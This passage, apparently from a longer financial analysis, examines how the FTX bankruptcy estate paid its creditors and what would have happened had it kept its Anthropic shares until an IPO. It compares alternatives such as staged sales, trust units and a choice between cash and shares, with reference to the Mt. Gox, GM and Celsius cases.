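In May 2024 the estate forecast that customers and crypto lenders would recover between 118% and 142% of their claims. The lower figure was for claims of $50,000 or less, which the plan pays early. Fortune (2025) reported the first of those payments, $1.2 billion, in February 2025. Customers with larger claims had to wait until May.

FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution of about $900 million for 31 July 2026. It brought total repayments to 105% of claims for larger customers, 103% for ordinary creditors and crypto lenders, and 120% for small claims, according to Unchained's *FTX to Send Roughly $900 Million to Creditors in Fifth Distribution*. The estate has paid out about $11 billion in total, according to an estimate published by the crypto exchange LCX. More may follow, since the estate asked the court in 2026 to let it cut its reserve for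 disputed claims from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion, as ValueTheMarkets' *FTX Provides Update on Creditor Distributions and Restructuring Process* noted.

Preferred shareholders have received $95 million, although larger customers have not yet received all their interest. The money comes from a separate pool of assets that the Justice Department took from FTX insiders in the criminal cases. Under a side agreement, these shareholders get 18% of the proceeds, up to $230 million. Unchained's *FTX Bankruptcy Estate Reveals Up to $230 Million Will Be Set Aside* reported that some creditors objected to the timing, because the estate signed the agreement almost two weeks after voting on the plan closed. In a statement that Binance reposted, the estate replied that everything under its control would go to creditors, and that the Justice Department regarded the shareholders as victims too. The $95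 million is less than 5% of the $1.97 billion that their shares entitle them to in a liquidation.

### Where an extra $40 billion would go

Suppose the estate had kept the shares, sold them after the IPO and ended up with $40 billion more than it actually did. That is slightly less than the missed gain on paper.

Any extra money from the shares would have gone first to unpaid interest. By the end of May 2025, when larger customers got their first payment, interest had reached 23% of their claims, and a little more has built up since on the unpaid balances. Full payment would therefore be about 125% of their claims, and they have received 105%. They are still owed about $1.6 billion on claims of $8.2 billion, and including other creditors raises the total owed to about $2 billion.

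| Recipient | Amount | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and other creditors, as unpaid interest | about $2 billion | The plan requires it; the amount is an estimate |
| Customers and crypto lenders, through the remission fund | $4 billion | The plan and the CFTC settlement provide for it |
| The IRS and other agencies | about $0.9 billion | Based on 2024 estimates, which left one tax claim blank |
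| Preferred shareholders | about $2 billion | The plan sets their place; they might claim more |
| Investors with damages claims, then common shareholders | about $31 billion | The plan sets the order; who would collect is conjecture |

Larger customers would end up with roughly 170% of their petition-date claims. Customers with small claims, about 98% of all customers, would get nothing more. Their interest stopped accruing at the first distribution, and the plan excludes them from the remission fund unless the estate arranges a different split.

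Some of the customers' share would also have gone to investors who were never customers. Unchained notes that many creditors sold their claims years ago to distressed-debt funds, which now collect the payments.

The table's figures are before tax. At the 21% federal corporate rate, the tax on a $40 billion gain would be $8.4 billion, though the plan's trust may be able to pass it on to its beneficiaries.

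Nobody can say who would have collected the last $31 billion. Bankman-Fried was the largest common shareholder, but a court would have had to decide whether he could collect on his shares, because the plan cancels claims held by the people who controlled FTX but puts common shares in a separate class. If he could, the government would probably have taken the money to satisfy the $11.02 billion forfeiture order against him. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) explains that this order is separate from the estate's payments. Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review his case in September 2026.

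Without the negotiated plan, customers would probably have done worse. In an ordinary liquidation, creditors are paid their claims first, then fines and penalties are paid, then creditors get interest at "the legal rate", which many courts take to be the lower federal rate. Owners get whatever remains. The CFTC had filed claims of $8.7 billion for penalties and another $8.7 billion for disgorgement, meaning the surrender of profits from wrongdoing, and it would have had no agreement to pass that money on. Under settled law, creditors can't collect more than full payment while owners get nothing. We can only guess how hard the agencies would have bargained if they had known that the estate would end up with $40 billion more.

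### If the customers had owned the shares

The answer changes if the shares belonged to the customers, because the constructive trust that four customers sought in February 2024 can cover an asset's later rise in value as well as the money spent on it. In the English case *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), a man used money he held for property buyers to pay some of the premiums on his life insurance. After his death the buyers won a proportionate share of the £1 million payout, many times the amount of their money he had spent on premiums.

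FTX's customers had evidence for part of such a claim, because the prosecution's expert had traced the $500 million to their deposits. But they also had to prove that FTX held the deposits in trust. The estate called the exchange's terms of service "a self-contradictory mess". Under those terms, customers owned their digital assets, but FTX did not have to keep those assets separate, and the ownership language did not cover cash deposits.

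The plan settled the question before any court decided it for the Anthropic shares. Under the settlement, all assets that FTX had listed in its filings belong to the estate, and customers gave up arguments based on tracing. In return, they got priority on 66% of the general pool after costs and other higher-priority claims were paid. In *Opinion and Order*, Ambro (2025) affirmed the plan's confirmation on appeal. The matter is therefore closed for FTX, and how customers would have fared at trial is conjecture. Even if they had won, a new dispute would have followed, because customers who joined after Alameda paid for the shares had not funded the purchase.

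Through forfeiture, prosecutors can seize property bought with stolen money, and the Justice Department can give the proceeds to victims. However, its regulations limit each victim to what their losses were worth when they occurred, without interest. If the government had taken the Anthropic shares and held them until the IPO, it could have covered those losses and had tens of billions of dollars left, with no duty under those rules to give customers the rest.

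### Who carries the risk of waiting

If the shares had become worthless and everything else had stayed the same, larger customers would now have recovered about 92% of their claims instead of 105%. That estimate spreads the lost sale proceeds across roughly $9.9 billion of larger claims.

The estate expected a wider margin when it sold. Its May 2024 forecast put the money available at $14.5 billion to $16.3 billion, against $11.2 billion of claims and $2.7 billion of interest. Without the Anthropic money, the low forecast would still have covered the claims, but creditors would have lost at least $700 million in interest. FTX's shareholders were due nothing under the same forecast, so keeping the shares would have risked only the creditors' money.

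Creditors' potential gains were limited, but the limit was higher than either side of the "capped claims" argument tends to assume. Under the confirmed plan, creditors would have received most of the first $6 billion or so of any gain and almost nothing after that. Holding the shares until Anthropic's September 2025 valuation would therefore have benefited mainly creditors, while later gains would have gone mainly to shareholders. In the spring of 2024, though, the CFTC had not yet agreed to the remission fund, and without it creditors could count only on the interest on their claims.

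Customers can answer that they needed any further gains on the shares because full payment in dollars did not cover their losses. A customer who held one bitcoin has received about $17,700, or 105% of its value on the petition date. Bitcoin was trading above $100,000 in late May 2025, when larger customers got their first payment. "FTX creditors are not whole," said Sunil Kavuri, one of the customers who had objected to the Anthropic sale. The estate partly accepted this argument, basing its proposal to the CFTC on the view that customers' losses exceeded the petition-date value of their accounts.

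This gave customers a good reason to want a risky asset, at least those who had deposited crypto and were used to large price swings. It gave the estate a weaker reason to hold one for them. Even with an extra $40 billion, the owner of one bitcoin would have received about $28,700 under the plan.

### Other ways to handle the shares

Bankman-Fried's alternative was for the bankruptcy team to do nothing. Creditors of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo bitcoin exchange that failed in 2014, found a better alternative. Japanese bankruptcy law had fixed their claims at about $480 per bitcoin. When the price rose sharply in 2017, the coins still in the estate became worth more than all the claims, and the surplus was due to go to shareholders, mainly a company owned by the exchange's former chief executive. The creditors petitioned for a change, and in 2018 a Tokyo court moved the case into civil rehabilitation,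 a procedure that allowed payment in bitcoin. Repayments in coins began in July 2024.

FTX could not have copied this directly, because it had only a small fraction of the coins it owed customers, and no customer had deposited Anthropic shares. But the case shows that creditors can keep a gain if they receive the asset itself.

**Keeping part of the block** would have been the simplest change. The estate already held the shares, so it needed neither a transfer nor new consent from Anthropic, and the plan left more than 200 other equity investments for later sale. Creditors would have carried the risk, but they would have gained almost as much from keeping only the 15 million shares in the second sale as from keeping the whole block. At the first close, those 15 million shares were worth more than twice the roughly $6 billion that creditors could collect under the plan.

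Louis d'Origny, the FTX customer who ran a claims platform, recommended that the estate sell its Solana tokens in stages. With the Anthropic shares, each stage would have meant another round of buyers, restrictions and rights of first refusal. If the estate had sold the second portion at the March 2025 funding price, it would have raised $845 million, $393 million more than it did. Creditors would have received nearly all of the difference, but they would also have borne ten more months of risk.

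**Units in a trust** could have given creditors the gain on the shares without a cap. After General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy, a trust for the old company's unsecured creditors held shares and warrants in the new GM and issued units to those creditors. An FTX version would have had to count each unit as payment at its value on the day of issue, so that the holder kept any later rise in value. If the trust had paid its proceeds into the general pool, the surplus would still have gone to shareholders. The estate's lawyers would also have had to fit the units within the exemption from registration that bankruptcy law gives some securities issued under a plan. Anthropic would probably have had to approve the transfer to the trust, and the estate would have had to hold the shares until the plan took effect in early 2025.

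**A choice between cash and shares** would have put the risk on the people who wanted it. Celsius, a crypto lender that also failed in 2022, gave its creditors crypto and shares in a new bitcoin-mining company. FTX's ballots already offered choices, such as cutting a larger claim to $50,000 in exchange for faster payment. At the 2024 sale price of $30 a share, a customer who gave up $3,000 of a claim would have received 100 Anthropic shares, worth $97,170 at the first close. The shares would have covered only about 12% of all claims, so the estate would have had to ration them if many people asked.

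Anthropic had a strong reason to refuse direct ownership by customers. US securities law generally requires a private company of its size to file public reports once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who aren't accredited investors. FTX was dealing with hundreds of thousands of claims. A trust might have avoided the problem by acting as a single shareholder, but it would still have needed Anthropic's consent, and FTX's shareholders could have argued in court that $30 a share was too low a price for transferring the shares to creditors.
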